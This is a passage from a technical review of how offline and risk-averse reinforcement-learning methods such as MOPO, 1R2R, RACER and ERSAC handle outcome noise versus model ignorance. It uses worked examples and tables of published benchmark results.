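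Random inputs are also unlike most real dangers. Charpentier and colleagues tried milder disturbances to the states, the actions or the way the environment responded. The two better methods consistently became more uncertain when the states changed. Changes to the actions were the hardest to detect, and none of the four methods guarantees detecting them. If a drone's motor weakens, its position and laser readings may look ordinary for some time. To notice the fault, a detector would have to compare the drone's actual movement after each command with the expected movement.

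### When unfamiliar places are also volatile

A defender of return spread could accept all of this and still want to keep the signal, because it can be correlated with ignorance without measuring it. Unfamiliar places are often volatile. A drone in denser clutter than it has ever seen faces more hidden obstacles, and its critic may correctly extend the pattern that more clutter means more varied returns. The signal takes almost no extra computation, since the critic has already predicted the quantiles. Acting on CVaR also helped Bernhard and colleagues' car when the spread came from the model's own errors.

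This argument is reasonable, but it depends on how strongly volatility correlates with unfamiliarity. Suppose an alarm flags exactly the volatile states, and that in one building 80% of unfamiliar states and 20% of familiar ones are volatile. The alarm then detects unfamiliar states with an AUC of 0.8. In another building, most unfamiliar rooms are empty halls with glass walls, and only 20% are volatile, the same share as for familiar rooms. The AUC there is 0.5, no better than chance, although the critic has not changed. A designer who measured 0.8 in the first building would have no reason to suspect this.

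Testing the argument requires four kinds of states: familiar and calm, familiar and volatile, unfamiliar and calm, and unfamiliar and volatile. Researchers could create them in the drone simulator by keeping some obstacle shapes out of training and separately varying how unpredictably the obstacles move. They should report the AUC of return spread and of ensemble disagreement on the same states, scoring the two unfamiliar groups separately. If spread detects only the unfamiliar states that are volatile, it is responding to volatility. If it also detects the calm ones across many training runs and several kinds of unfamiliar obstacle, the defender has a much stronger case than theory would suggest. The same design would work for the noise that a learned dynamics model predicts.

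The test should also record what happens after the alarm. A drone that detects an unfamiliar room and lowers α may do worse than one that simply hovers, and a detection score would not measure that difference.

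## Predicted noise used as a penalty for model error in MOPO

A learned dynamics model predicts the next state instead of the return, but it often outputs a spread as well, and researchers have also used that spread as a warning. *MOPO* (Yu, Thomas and colleagues, 2020), short for model-based offline policy optimization, subtracts it from the reward. An offline agent can train inside a model fitted to its recorded data, but the model becomes less accurate further from those data, and training favours actions whose reward the model overestimates. On the driving grid, the planner went wrong in a similar way when it steered along cells that happened to have clean records.

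MOPO works in four steps:

1. Train several neural networks on the recorded transitions. Given a state and an action, each network outputs a Gaussian distribution for the next state and reward, with a mean and a standard deviation for every component.
2. Start from a recorded state and simulate a few steps, using a randomly chosen network for each.
3. Replace each predicted reward r with r − λu, where u estimates the model's error for that state and action, and λ sets the size of the penalty.
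4. Train the policy on the simulated steps together with the recorded ones.

### A lower bound on the true return

Suppose an episode follows the learned model for the first few steps and the real environment from then on. Moving the switch one step later changes the mean return only by replacing the real outcome of that step with the model's prediction. Adding up these changes gives the difference between a policy's mean return in the model and in the real environment.

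Each one-step error is at most c × d. Here d is the distance between the predicted and true distributions of the next state, and c limits how much future reward can depend on that state. If rewards lie between −1 and 1 and γ = 0.99, c is 100. Now suppose that u is at least as large as d for every state and action. With λ = γc,

true mean return ≥ mean return in the model with rewards r − λu

A policy must then do at least as well in reality as in the penalised model. Yu and colleagues also prove that the trained policy's true return is at least that of any other policy, minus 2λ times the total u that the other policy accumulates in the model. The policy that collected the data should accumulate little u, so the trained policy should do nearly as well as that policy, or better.

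The CVaR theorem covered errors only up to a factor of 1/α. This bound covers errors of any size, as long as u is large enough, but u must be large enough everywhere, including where there are no data. Yu and colleagues state this condition as an assumption. Their implementation then uses

u(s, a) = max over i of ‖σᵢ(s, a)‖

where σᵢ contains the standard deviations predicted by network i, and the bars combine them into one number. Each σᵢ is an estimate of how much the next state varies from one attempt to the next, which is outcome randomness. If every network predicts the same mean and a standard deviation of 0.3, the penalty is 0.3λ, although the networks don't disagree at all.

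The bound depends on model error, which even a perfect noise estimate doesn't measure. If the real next state is noisy and the model predicts the noise correctly, the real and predicted distributions are the same, so d is 0 and the theory requires no penalty. Yu and colleagues say they wanted u to capture both kinds of uncertainty. They acknowledge that their estimate "lacks theoretical guarantees" but found it accurate enough in practice. They leave λ for the user to tune and recommend a larger value if u underestimates the error, but that can't help where u is close to zero.

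### Why predicted noise can track error

There is a good reason why the penalty might work anyway. Suppose the true next state s′ is m plus random noise with variance v, and a network predicts a mean of μ and a variance of σ². Training minimises the average of

½ log σ² + (s′ − μ)² / (2σ²)

The first term penalises a large σ, and the second penalises a σ that is too small for the errors the network makes. Setting the derivative with respect to σ² to zero shows that the best σ² is the average of (s′ − μ)², which is

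σ² = v + (m − μ)²

The fitted variance is therefore the noise variance v plus the squared error of the predicted mean. If the environment has no noise, v is 0 and only the squared error remains.

The usual tests use D4RL, a collection of datasets for offline learning that includes recordings of simulated robots such as the one-legged Hopper and the two-legged HalfCheetah and Walker2d. The robots move in the MuJoCo physics simulator, which is deterministic. *Deep Autoregressive Density Nets vs Neural Ensembles for Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Benechehab, Thomas and Kégl, 2024) points out that all the model's error on these tasks is therefore epistemic, while in a noisy environment the predicted variance mixes epistemic uncertainty with the environment's randomness.

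They also showed that predicted variance can work well as a penalty when the simulator has no noise. They replaced the ensemble with a single model that predicts the components of the next state one after another, and used its predicted standard deviation as the penalty. On three of four Hopper datasets, the resulting policies scored between 64 and 71, compared with 14 to 32 for an ensemble whose penalty they had chosen from three candidates. On the fourth, the two scored about the same. The comparison rests on three training runs per dataset, and the models differed in more than their penalties, but it shows that detecting model error in a deterministic simulator doesn't always require an ensemble.

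However, the equation applies only to the data used for fitting. A flexible network can overfit, so that its errors and σ are both small on the training data but its errors on new data are larger. In regions without data, nothing makes σ match the error.

Noise also makes the penalty less sensitive to model error, even where there is plenty of data. Suppose the model's error is 0.01 in one state and 0.1 in another. Without noise, the second penalty is ten times the first. If both states also have noise with a standard deviation of 0.3, the fitted standard deviations are 0.300 and 0.316, a difference of about 5%. The order is still correct only because the noise is the same in both states.

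### A gravel yard and an icy ramp

If the noise varies, the order can reverse. Suppose a delivery robot must choose between a gravel yard and an icy ramp. It has 50,000 recorded steps on gravel, where its wheels slip and each command moves it 1 metre on average, with a standard deviation of 0.3 metres. Its other records come from smooth indoor floors, where each command moves it almost exactly 1 metre. It has no records of ice, but the ramp's sensor readings resemble those from a smooth floor, so the networks make the same prediction there. The robot would actually slide 3 metres and fall off. A normal step earns 1 point and a fall loses 20.

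| | Gravel yard | Icy ramp |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded steps | 50,000 | 0 |
| Predicted mean movement | 1 m | 1 m |
| Typical error of that mean | about 0.001 m | 2 m |
| Predicted standard deviation, used as u | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| Penalised reward with λ = 1 | 0.70 | 0.99 |
| Penalised reward with λ = 3 | 0.10 | 0.97 |
| True mean reward | 1 | −20 |

The robot takes the ramp. The ramp's penalized reward of 0.99 was supposed to be a lower bound on its true reward, which is −20. Raising λ to make the robot more careful would only make the gravel look even worse compared with the ramp.

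Ensemble disagreement would remove almost all of the penalty on the gravel, because networks trained on 50,000 steps should agree closely about the mean. It would detect the ramp only if the networks extrapolated differently there.

### Comparing the penalties with the true error

Researchers can measure how closely the penalty follows the model's error, because a simulator can supply the true next state. Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021) did this in two ways in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. In the transfer test, they trained models on one dataset and evaluated them on others, recorded from the same robot under different policies. In the rollout test, they trained policies inside the model without any penalty and selected those whose returns the model overestimated most. They ran these policies in the model, then replayed every state and action in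 the real simulator. The rollout test is closer to the danger that MOPO addresses, because it uses the errors that a policy exploits.

The table gives the rank correlation between each penalty and the true error. A value of 1 means the penalty ranks the predictions exactly by their true error, and 0 means it doesn't help predict that ranking.

| Penalty | HalfCheetah, transfer | Hopper, transfer | HalfCheetah, rollouts | Hopper, rollouts |
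|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest predicted standard deviation (MOPO) | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| Largest difference between two networks' means | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| Ensemble standard deviation | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.79 |

The ensemble standard deviation combines the average predicted noise with the variance of the networks' means, as in the law of total variance. It performed best throughout, but MOPO's penalty did nearly as well, and matched pure disagreement on the HalfCheetah rollouts. These results reasonably support MOPO's penalty on these robots. They can't show how the penalties would compare in a noisy environment, because the simulators are deterministic. Lu and colleagues noted that research on model-based offline learning had so far considered only deterministic environments.

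They also tested how well the penalties detected the largest 10% of errors. MOPO's penalty did so with an AUC of 0.89. It was worse at detecting the 10% of simulated steps furthest from the recorded data, with an AUC of 0.76, and the other two penalties in the table reached only 0.77 and 0.79. All of them could be small far from the data. Lu and colleagues suggest that this may be an advantage, since a model can remain accurate outside the data and a policy can then make use of those regions. That is plausible for a robot whose physics stays the same everywhere, but on the icy ramp a small penalty far from the data causes the fall.

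For the largest 1% of errors, the AUC rose to 0.92, but the average precision was only 0.20, so about four in five alarms were false, averaged over thresholds. The AUC looks much better because it isn't affected by how rare large errors are.

Tuning gave mixed support to MOPO's choice of penalty. Lu and colleagues searched for the best penalty and settings on 12 datasets. The search selected MOPO's penalty on three, the ensemble standard deviation or its square on the other nine, and pure disagreement on none. On the three datasets where MOPO's penalty was selected, the best λ ranged from 4.6 to 39. If u were a reliable bound on the error, λ would follow from the theory and would not need to be tuned.

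### When the penalty beat the true error

Yu and colleagues had themselves compared penalties by measuring the returns of the trained policies. Two of their tasks came from D4RL. The other two required behaviour that the data didn't contain. A HalfCheetah recorded while running had to jump, and a four-legged robot called Ant, recorded while running straight ahead, had to run at a 30-degree angle.

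| Penalty | HalfCheetah | Walker2d | HalfCheetah jumping | Ant at an angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest predicted standard deviation | 6,406 | 1,916 | 4,017 | 2,531 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 6,449 | 1,924 | 3,577 | 2,256 |
| None | 6,409 | 1,421 | −981 | 19 |
| True model error | 6,984 | not tested | 3,819 | not tested |

Predicted noise did as well as disagreement on the D4RL tasks and better on the other two, where the policy had to leave the data. Those two results are the best evidence for MOPO's penalty, though one would expect a noise estimate to fail on such tasks. Each lead is about two standard errors over six training runs, so the leads may be real but are uncertain. The policy did fairly well when the Ant had to run at 45 degrees but failed at 60 and 90, so there was also a limit to how far it could go from the data.

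On the jumping task, though, penalizing predicted noise also worked better than penalizing the true model error, by a margin at least as statistically clear as its lead over disagreement. No estimate of the error can be more accurate than the error itself, so either this was luck or the penalty helped the policy in some way other than by measuring model error.

In *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) replaced the learned model with the real simulator and left the rest of the training procedure unchanged. They took the penalties to be zero because there was no model error. Most of the policies collapsed, although they should have improved if model error had been the only problem. The table compares these policies with ones trained in a learned model with a more recent penalty based on disagreement. A score of 100 corresponds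 roughly to an expert, and each cell lists the results for three datasets.

| Robot | Learned model with penalty | Real simulator, no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 75, 72, 108 | 72, 72, 85 |
| Hopper | 107, 104, 113 | 17, 72, 6 |
| Walker2d | 88, 90, 115 | 7, 8, 8 |

The cause is that the simulated runs are short, usually one to five steps. Some states can be reached on the last step but never earlier. The critic uses its predicted value for such a state as part of the training target for the step before. But no simulated step starts from that state, so training never corrects its value. Because the policy is trained to maximize predicted value, it moves toward the states whose uncorrected values are too high, and the error then spreads back to earlier states. In these experiments the predicted values grew beyond 10¹⁰, while the reward per step stayed below 10. In a small test environment,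 correcting the values of only these states, which were 0.4% of the states used, solved the problem.

Sims and colleagues conclude that the penalties had mostly prevented this failure by accident. States at the edge of reach tend to lie far from the recorded data, where the penalties also tend to be higher. The variance among several value networks is high at these states, and MOPO's penalty correlated with that variance at 0.49 on a Hopper dataset, 0.43 on Walker2d and 0.27 on HalfCheetah. When they replaced the penalty with the lowest prediction from an ensemble of value networks, the policies trained in the real simulator scored between 76 and 109 on all nine datasets.

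The correlations are modest, and the experiment tests what happens without a penalty, not with a faulty one. The HalfCheetah agent also performed fairly well without one. Sims and colleagues add that the learned models for these robots are highly accurate, so there was little model error for a penalty to prevent, and that harder environments may have both problems. Still, their result makes it much harder to infer from a good benchmark score that a penalty detects model error. The collapse came from the critic's ignorance about values, which a noise estimate for the next state doesn't measure.

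With a perfect model, MOPO's penalty would be zero only in a deterministic environment. In the gravel yard, a perfect model would still predict a standard deviation of 0.3, and MOPO would still subtract a penalty for it. Testing whether this matters requires simulators with real noise. Researchers later used such simulators for 1R2R, a method that applies one tail measure to both kinds of uncertainty.

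### Chemotherapy doses from 40 patients

In medicine, outcomes are noisy and trial and error is dangerous, so offline learning is attractive. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments*, a master's thesis by Shiranthika (2021), used MOPO's penalty in a system that recommends drug doses. It combined MOPO with a second method that lowers the predicted values of actions the policy favours but the data don't support. Shiranthika had records from 40 patients with stage 4 colon cancer at a hospital in Taiwan, and trained the system on 27 of them and tested it on 7.

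The thesis claims that the system handles chemotherapy scheduling well and could support junior oncologists' decisions. It also says that, with well-calibrated uncertainty estimates and a suitable λ, the penalty should in theory allow only safe improvements on the policy in the records. In practice, it adds, MOPO often fails to match expert performance even when the data include examples of that performance.

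MOPO's safety claim depends on a lower bound on the policy's return, which needs an estimate of how wrong the model's prediction is. A noise estimate can be well calibrated, meaning that outcomes vary as much as it predicts, without measuring this error. For example, two patients with the same tumour size, age and side effects can respond differently to the same dose for reasons missing from the records. Adding more patients to the data doesn't remove this variation from the fitted variance. MOPO would therefore penalize a drug with variable effects even if those effects were well documented.

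As the number of training patients rose from 5 to 27, the average difference between the recommended doses and the doses patients had received fell by more than half. Shiranthika interprets this as increasing accuracy. The drop shows that the system came closer to the oncologist's decisions, partly by design, since each recommendation gives 40% of the weight to the policy in the records. The drop isn't evidence that the penalty detects errors in the model.

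Oxaliplatin is one of the six drugs that the system can recommend, but only one of the 40 patients had received it. Shiranthika excluded that patient from the main dataset because the course of treatment was too short or too long. The predicted spread for a dose of oxaliplatin is therefore based entirely on extrapolation, and it could be as narrow as the spread for the icy ramp. The system did not recommend oxaliplatin to any of the seven test patients, but the penalty could not be relied on to prevent such a recommendation.

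## Two systems that apply one tail measure to both kinds of uncertainty

MOPO's theory called for a penalty on model error alone, but other researchers pool outcome randomness and model ignorance on purpose. A fall damages a robot just as much when a poor model causes it as when bad luck does, so an agent could avoid bad outcomes whatever their cause. *One Risk to Rule Them All* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2022) takes this view and argues that one risk measure can replace two separate techniques. This is attractive because the agent gets a single number for each action, and nobody has to decide how to weigh ignorance against noise.

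Their method, 1R2R, learns offline inside a model fitted to recorded data, as MOPO does. *RACER* (Stachowicz and Levine, 2024) applies the same idea to a small off-road car that learns while it drives.

### Choosing the next state from the worst candidates

1R2R changes the simulated experience from which the policy learns:

1. Train seven networks on the recorded transitions, each of which predicts a Gaussian distribution for the next state and reward. Keep the five that predict held-out data best.
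2. Start from a recorded state, let the policy choose an action, and draw ten candidate next states from the five networks' pooled predictions.
3. Rank the candidates by the value that the critic gives them, and keep only the worst fraction α. At α = 0.5, the worst five each get a probability of 0.2. At α = 0.9, only the best candidate drops out.
4. Draw the next state from the candidates that remain, and stop after one step or five, depending on the dataset.
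5. Train the policy and the critic on batches that are half simulated and half recorded.

The candidates can differ because each network predicts noise or because the networks disagree, and the ranking treats both the same way. Rigter and colleagues work this out for a state with a single component. Let σ_A be the standard deviation of the noise, σ_E the standard deviation of the networks' means, and K the change in value per unit of change in the next state. If V is the value at the average predicted state, then

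CVaR_α = V − c_α |K| √(σ_A² + σ_E²)

where c_α is about 0.8 at α = 0.5 and 0.2 at α = 0.9. The two variances add up, as in the law of total variance.

This improves on MOPO's penalty at the icy ramp if the networks disagree there. If their predictions differ by about a metre, the total is 1 for the ramp and 0.3 for the gravel yard, so the robot stays off the ice. Otherwise it takes the ramp, as it did under MOPO.

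The reweighting happens at every step, so it is a form of dynamic CVaR. Even with α = 0.9, it can raise a trajectory's probability about 38,000-fold over a hundred steps.

### Noisy robots, currency and HIV drugs

Rigter and colleagues compared 1R2R with ORAAC and CODAC, which treat the two kinds of uncertainty separately. Both use a distributional critic to maximise CVaR. To cope with missing data, ORAAC keeps the policy close to the one that collected the data, while CODAC lowers the predicted values of actions that the data don't support.

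On the deterministic D4RL robots the aim was a high mean return, so 1R2R's risk-aversion was useful only for avoiding unfamiliar actions. It was competitive with the best risk-neutral methods. On one Hopper dataset it scored 93, against 69 for CODAC and 68 for MOPO. On another it scored 82, against 88 for CODAC and 24 for MOPO. Without the reweighting, training diverged on at least three of the twelve datasets, and with one network instead of five it diverged on at least two. The reweighting didn't help everywhere. On the second Hopper dataset, 1R2R scored 89 without it and 46 with a single network, so having several networks mattered more there than the reweighting.

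Rigter and colleagues then added random forces, like gusts of wind, to Hopper and Walker2d. MOPO's benchmarks were deterministic, so they had left out this kind of test. The random forces changed the ranking of methods. IQL, a risk-neutral method, had done well on the deterministic robots but did very badly on the noisy ones.

The table gives the mean return over the worst tenth of episodes, averaged over two robots and two noise levels. A score of 100 equals an expert's average return. The medium data come from a half-trained policy, the medium-replay data from all of that policy's training, and the medium-expert data from a mixture of that policy and an expert. CQL is a risk-neutral method that lowers the values of unsupported actions.

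| Method | Medium | Medium-replay | Medium-expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1R2R | 31.2 | 42.9 | 36.6 |
| CODAC | 32.4 | 34.4 | 36.5 |
| ORAAC | 13.2 | 7.0 | 10.7 |
| CQL | 36.8 | 31.5 | 58.9 |

1R2R beat ORAAC easily, but its lead over CODAC comes entirely from the medium-replay data. On the other two kinds of data, CQL had a better tail than 1R2R, although it isn't designed to avoid a bad one. Rigter and colleagues note that methods that learn a model tend to do worse on data from a mixture of policies, which may explain the medium-expert results. In these tests, policies that rarely fell over had good tails whether or not they were trained to avoid bad ones.

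Two further tasks are closer to real applications. In the first, an agent must convert 100 units of one currency into another before a deadline while the exchange rate moves at random. In the second, it chooses doses of two HIV drugs for a simulated patient over 1,000 days, and the drugs' effectiveness varies randomly. RAMBO, an earlier method by Rigter and colleagues, guards only against model ignorance, by training the model to make pessimistic predictions for unfamiliar actions.

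| Method | Currency, worst tenth | Currency, mean | HIV, worst tenth | HIV, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1R2R | 64.0 | 78.8 | 53.9 | 73.5 |
| 1R2R without reweighting | 31.4 | 99.7 | 41.2 | 56.7 |
| 1R2R with one network | 61.3 | 80.1 | 47.3 | 64.3 |
| CODAC | 67.6 | 74.0 | 26.7 | 59.9 |
| ORAAC | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 6.6 |
| RAMBO | 28.7 | 99.6 | 52.5 | 73.3 |
| MOPO | 55.0 | 64.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

In the currency task, the reweighting doubled the average of the worst tenth and lowered the mean by a fifth. Using one network instead of five made little difference, so there was probably little model ignorance to avoid, and the effect probably came mostly from aversion to randomness. MOPO also had a much better tail and a much lower mean than RAMBO on this task, as one would expect if its noise penalty acted as unintended risk-aversion. However, its scores varied a great deal between training runs.

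On the HIV task, RAMBO, which has no aversion to randomness, did about as well as 1R2R, so the result doesn't show that the tail measure was needed. MOPO scored zero, which fits the worry about penalising noise in a noisy environment, but Rigter and colleagues didn't look for the cause.

They say their work "demonstrates that risk-aversion alone is sufficient to avoid distributional shift", meaning a policy's drift away from its data. One of their own tests counts against this claim. Half of every training batch is normally recorded transitions, which model error can't affect. When they trained only on simulated steps, the average tail score on six noisy Walker2d datasets fell from 28.5 to 7.2. In a separate change, tripling the number of networks should have improved the estimate of the model's ignorance, but it lowered the score from 28.5 to 23.6.

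The choice of α is also a problem for safety claims. Rigter and colleagues picked α and the number of simulated steps for each dataset by testing the policies in the true environment. They tuned the competing methods in the same way, so the comparison is fair, but someone with only a fixed dataset can't tune this way. The best α ranged from 0.5 to 0.9, although the target in every noisy task was the worst tenth of episodes. The tuned α therefore didn't reflect which tail the designers cared about or how wrong they believed the model to be.

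### An off-road car with a rising speed limit

RACER trains a one-tenth-scale radio-controlled car in the real world, so mistakes during training matter as well as those of the finished policy. The car drives round an outdoor course marked by GPS checkpoints and is rewarded for its speed towards the next checkpoint. The fastest policy drives close to the point where the car crashes or rolls over, and every crash can damage the car and interrupt training.

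An ensemble of distributional critics predicts the return. RACER pools their predictions into one distribution and trains the policy to maximise its CVaR, typically at the worst tenth. (Stachowicz and Levine write this as α = 0.9.)

A second mechanism limits the car's speed and raises the limit gradually. If the allowed range runs from v⁻ to v⁺, with midpoint μ and half-width η, the car turns the policy's requested speed a into

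η tanh((a − μ)/η) + μ

With a range of 0 to 2 m/s, a request for 1.2 m/s passes almost unchanged and a request for 5 m/s becomes just under 2 m/s. Training adjusts the limit v⁺ in whichever direction improves the pooled CVaR, so it should rise only while the critics' predictions about faster driving have low uncertainty. Early crashes then happen at low speed, where they do little harm.

On the real course, RACER crashed twice during training, never at more than 2 m/s. The comparison system, which used the standard risk-neutral method SAC, crashed four times, twice above that speed. RACER also ended up faster, at 3.32 m/s against 2.92, with laps of 5.2 seconds against 5.9. The gain in speed is encouraging, but the difference between two crashes and four could easily be luck.

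The simulations provide much better evidence. Stachowicz and Levine trained each method five times on flat and on bumpy ground and counted rollovers over 250,000 steps. WCSAC also maximises CVaR, but its critic can represent only a Gaussian distribution and doesn't represent ignorance.

| Method | Rollovers, flat | Final speed, flat | Rollovers, bumpy | Final speed, bumpy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 287 | 5.87 m/s | 363 | 4.23 m/s |
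| WCSAC | 253 | 2.33 m/s | 445 | 3.85 m/s |
| RACER | 69 | 6.81 m/s | 100 | 4.59 m/s |
| RACER without its treatment of ignorance | 122 | 6.10 m/s | 165 | 4.60 m/s |
| RACER without the speed limit | 108 | 6.92 m/s | 152 | 4.67 m/s |

RACER rolled over about a quarter as often as SAC and drove faster. Stachowicz and Levine suggest that a critic with fewer crashes to fit can estimate the returns from ordinary driving more accurately. WCSAC maximises a predicted CVaR but rolled over more often than SAC on bumpy ground, so that objective alone did not protect it, although its training was also unstable.

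Stachowicz and Levine wanted to keep failures low enough to get the fastest final policy. They say they are not offering the kind of safety constraint a full-scale autonomous car would need. Their method also assumes that some cautious actions, such as driving slowly, are safe from the start.

### Which part responds to missing data

Nothing in the usual training of a single distributional critic makes it predict a wider distribution where data are scarce. RACER adds two things that can widen its predictions there.

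One system pools the predictions of an ensemble of critics. Suppose four of five critics predict a certain return of 40, while the fifth predicts a 30% chance of a rollover, which returns 0, and a 70% chance of 40. The pooled chance of a rollover is 6%. The pooled mean is still 37.6, but the worst tenth of outcomes includes all of that 6%, so the pooled CVaR is 16. The five separate CVaRs are 40, 40, 40, 40 and 0, which average 32. Pooling therefore gives the fifth critic more influence than averaging the CVaRs would.

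Stachowicz and Levine prove that the pooled CVaR is never higher than the average of the critics' separate CVaRs. This follows from the formula used earlier to prove the dual form, in which CVaR is the highest value of q − (1/α) E[(q − Z)₊] over all q. The pooled CVaR is calculated with one q for all the critics, so it can't exceed the average obtained by choosing the best q for each critic.

If the same q is optimal for every critic, disagreement adds no extra penalty. In an example from Stachowicz and Levine's appendix, critic A predicts 10 or 20 with equal probability, and critic B predicts −10 or 20. Over the worst half of outcomes, their CVaRs are 10 and −10, and the pooled CVaR is 0, the average of the two. The critics' CVaRs differ by 20 points, but the agent gets the same value as it would if both critics predicted the pooled distribution. In Stachowicz and Levine's tests with randomly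 generated distributions, the extra penalty usually did grow with disagreement.

The other addition is a training term based on the entropy, or spread, of the critics' predictions. For states in the recorded data, it pushes the critics towards narrow predictions for actions within the current speed limit and wide predictions for the actions that the policy would take without the limit. RACER's critics thus learn to make uncertain predictions for speeds that the car isn't yet allowed to reach.

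This is sensible, but it depends on the limit, not on the amount of data. An unfamiliar hill doesn't appear among the recorded states, so the term doesn't widen the predictions for it, and only disagreement in the ensemble can flag it. Stachowicz and Levine expect the critics to disagree on unfamiliar inputs, but the truck experiment gave reason to doubt this. That ensemble needed large enough random priors to recognise fast cars, and the description of RACER's ensemble mentions no such priors.

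No experiment tests the ensemble and the entropy term separately. The version "without its treatment of ignorance" in the table lacks both. Removing them raised the number of rollovers by 77% on flat ground and 65% on bumpy ground, which is strong evidence that together they help, but it doesn't show how much of the benefit came from detecting missing data. Most of the benefit may have come from the entropy term holding back the speed limit, since the limit rises according to the same critics. To find out, researchers would have to remove each addition separately and test the car on ground excluded from training.

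In one simulated run that ended in a rollover, only one critic in the ensemble predicted the danger shortly before it happened. The pooled CVaR fell sharply while the pooled mean stayed high, which suggests that the tail measure can reflect a single critic's warning when the mean does not. But the protection can then depend on that one critic. If each critic in an ensemble of five independently had a 20% chance of recognising such a danger, all five would miss it about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Critics that learn from the same data tend to make the same mistakes, so the real figure would probably be higher.

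### Two options with the same CVaR

The argument for pooling is strongest for a single decision. To see where it stops working, suppose that a clear drive returns 10, a crash returns −20, and an agent has to choose between two roads:

- On road A, one drive in ten ends in a crash, at random. The agent knows this from thousands of records.
- On road B, either every drive ends in a crash or none does. A bridge may be too low for the vehicle, for example. The agent thinks there is a 10% chance that it is.

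| | Road A | Road B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a crash on the next drive | 10% | 10% |
| CVaR of one drive at α = 0.2 | −5 | −5 |
| Expected crashes in 1,000 drives | 100 | 100 |
| Likely number of crashes in 1,000 drives | 80 to 120 | 0 or 1,000 |
| Average crashes in the worst tenth of cases | about 117 | 1,000 |
| What one trial drive reveals | almost nothing | everything |

For a single drive, the pooled CVaR treats the roads alike, which is right for someone who has to make the drive and will never use either road again. A passenger has no reason to care whether a 10% risk comes from chance or from the driver's ignorance.

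Over 1,000 drives, the two roads differ, and an agent that can learn should try B once. If the bridge is high enough, which is 90% likely, the agent can keep using B and never crash. If not, it crashes once and uses A for the other 999 drives. The expected number of crashes is 0.1 × (1 + 99.9), or about 10, compared with 100 for an agent that always takes A. The CVaR of the next drive doesn't include the benefit of trying B, which comes on later drives. If there were also a safe detour that always returned 5, an agent that maximised that CVaR would take the detour every time and never learn whether the bridge is high enough.

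B should be a much greater concern for an agent that can't learn, or for a fleet of 1,000 vehicles that set out at once with the same policy. Random crashes largely average out across the fleet, but a shared mistake affects every vehicle.

One fair objection is that the example uses the wrong time scale. The same tail measure distinguishes the roads when applied to the total from all 1,000 drives, giving 117 crashes for one and 1,000 for the other. Pooling can therefore work if the calculation keeps the unknown fact fixed from one drive to the next and lets the agent learn from what happens. Rigter's thesis includes a method of this kind, which applies CVaR to the total return while the agent updates its beliefs about the environment. The thesis also notes that planning for the worst plausible model while ignoring randomness suits a policy that runs many times, because random variation between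 runs averages out.

1R2R draws from the pooled predictions again at every step, which turns a persistent unknown into something like fresh noise. Suppose one of the five networks predicts that the floor is slippery and the robot will slip at every step, while the other four predict no slips. If one randomly chosen network governed a whole five-step simulation, the robot would slip on every step in 20% of runs. With a new draw at each step, it does so in only 0.03% of runs (0.2⁵). Setting α = 0.5 doubles the chance of a slip at each step to 40%, but the robot still slips on all five steps in only 1% of runs. The policy therefore rarely trains on a floor that is slippery throughout. The risk aversion applied at each step partly compensates, since it may keep the robot off the floor altogether.

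1R2R and RACER can avoid an action that looks bad without identifying whether random outcomes or model ignorance make it look bad. Pooling the two kinds of uncertainty is therefore good enough for choosing an action if the tail measure covers the whole period that matters and the agent couldn't learn anything useful by acting. RACER can also learn from its crashes, and its speed limit reduces the damage they cause.

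A regulator needs more from a safety claim than a ranking of actions. If the danger is like road A's, the crash rate has been measured, and the regulator has to decide whether 100 crashes in 1,000 drives is acceptable. If it is like road B's, the obvious response is to measure the bridge before anyone drives under it. A regulator who sees only the pooled CVaR of −5 can't tell which response is needed or where the 10% came from. On road A it is the frequency of crashes, but on road B it may mean only that one network in ten predicted a crash, and a different set of networks could have given zero.

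Rigter and colleagues recognise part of this problem. They suggest composite risk measures as future work, which would let designers adjust the aversion to each source of uncertainty independently. They say this may matter if the estimates of either source are poorly calibrated.

Both systems also depend on the ensemble covering the truth, because reweighting can't add a low bridge that no network predicts.

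### Worst-case means instead of pooled tails

By contrast, a 2026 method called Epistemic Robust Soft Actor-Critic (ERSAC) guards only against model ignorance. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* introduces the method and criticizes ensembles because they "often conflate epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty", which makes it hard to tell an uncertain model from a random environment.

ERSAC's critics predict mean returns. At each state, the method builds a set of plausible values for all the actions together and trains the policy against the worst member of that set. SAC-N, an earlier method, takes the lowest prediction for each action separately. Suppose one critic predicts values of 10 and 0 for two actions, and another predicts 0 and 10. SAC-N gives both actions a value of 0, although each critic predicts 10 for one of them. If ERSAC's set contains only the critics' predictions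 and mixtures of them, a policy that takes each action half the time has a worst-case value of 5. ERSAC can instead fit an ellipsoid around the predictions, which also accounts for how the actions' values vary together.

On the two roads, ERSAC would behave very differently from a pooled CVaR. Its critics would all estimate A's average value as 7. If some of them valued B as if the bridge were low, the lowest estimate for B would be −20, so the agent would take A. But it would also prefer A to the safe detour, which is worth 5, and so accept an average of one crash in every ten drives. The paper leaves risk-aware objectives to future work.

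The experiments vary how cautious the data-collecting policy was. In one task, an operator decides when to replace a machine that wears out over ten stages. A risk-seeking operator replaces it at the ninth stage and a risk-averse one at the sixth. The risk-averse operator leaves few records of how a badly worn machine behaves, so an agent that learns from those records has little data about the states the operator was avoiding.

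The table shows mean returns for small datasets, averaged over three levels of caution in the data-collecting policy. A score of 100 matches the return of the reference optimal policy. ERSAC uses an ellipsoid that covers 90% of the critics' predictions.

| Task | SAC-N | ERSAC | Policy that collected the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine replacement, 100 transitions | 84 | 90 | 93 |
| CartPole, 1,000 transitions | 76 | 79 | 90 |
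| LunarLander, 1,000 transitions | 69 | 97 | 89 |

ERSAC beat SAC-N on all three, by a wide margin on LunarLander, and the gap shrank as the datasets grew. On the other two tasks, it still did worse than the policy that had produced the data. A faster version replaces the ensemble with one network that generates many plausible predictions. It took 0.10 seconds per round of training on LunarLander, compared with 0.35 for SAC-N. This version beat SAC-N on all five Atari games tested, and beat two other standard offline methods, CQL and IQL, on two of them.

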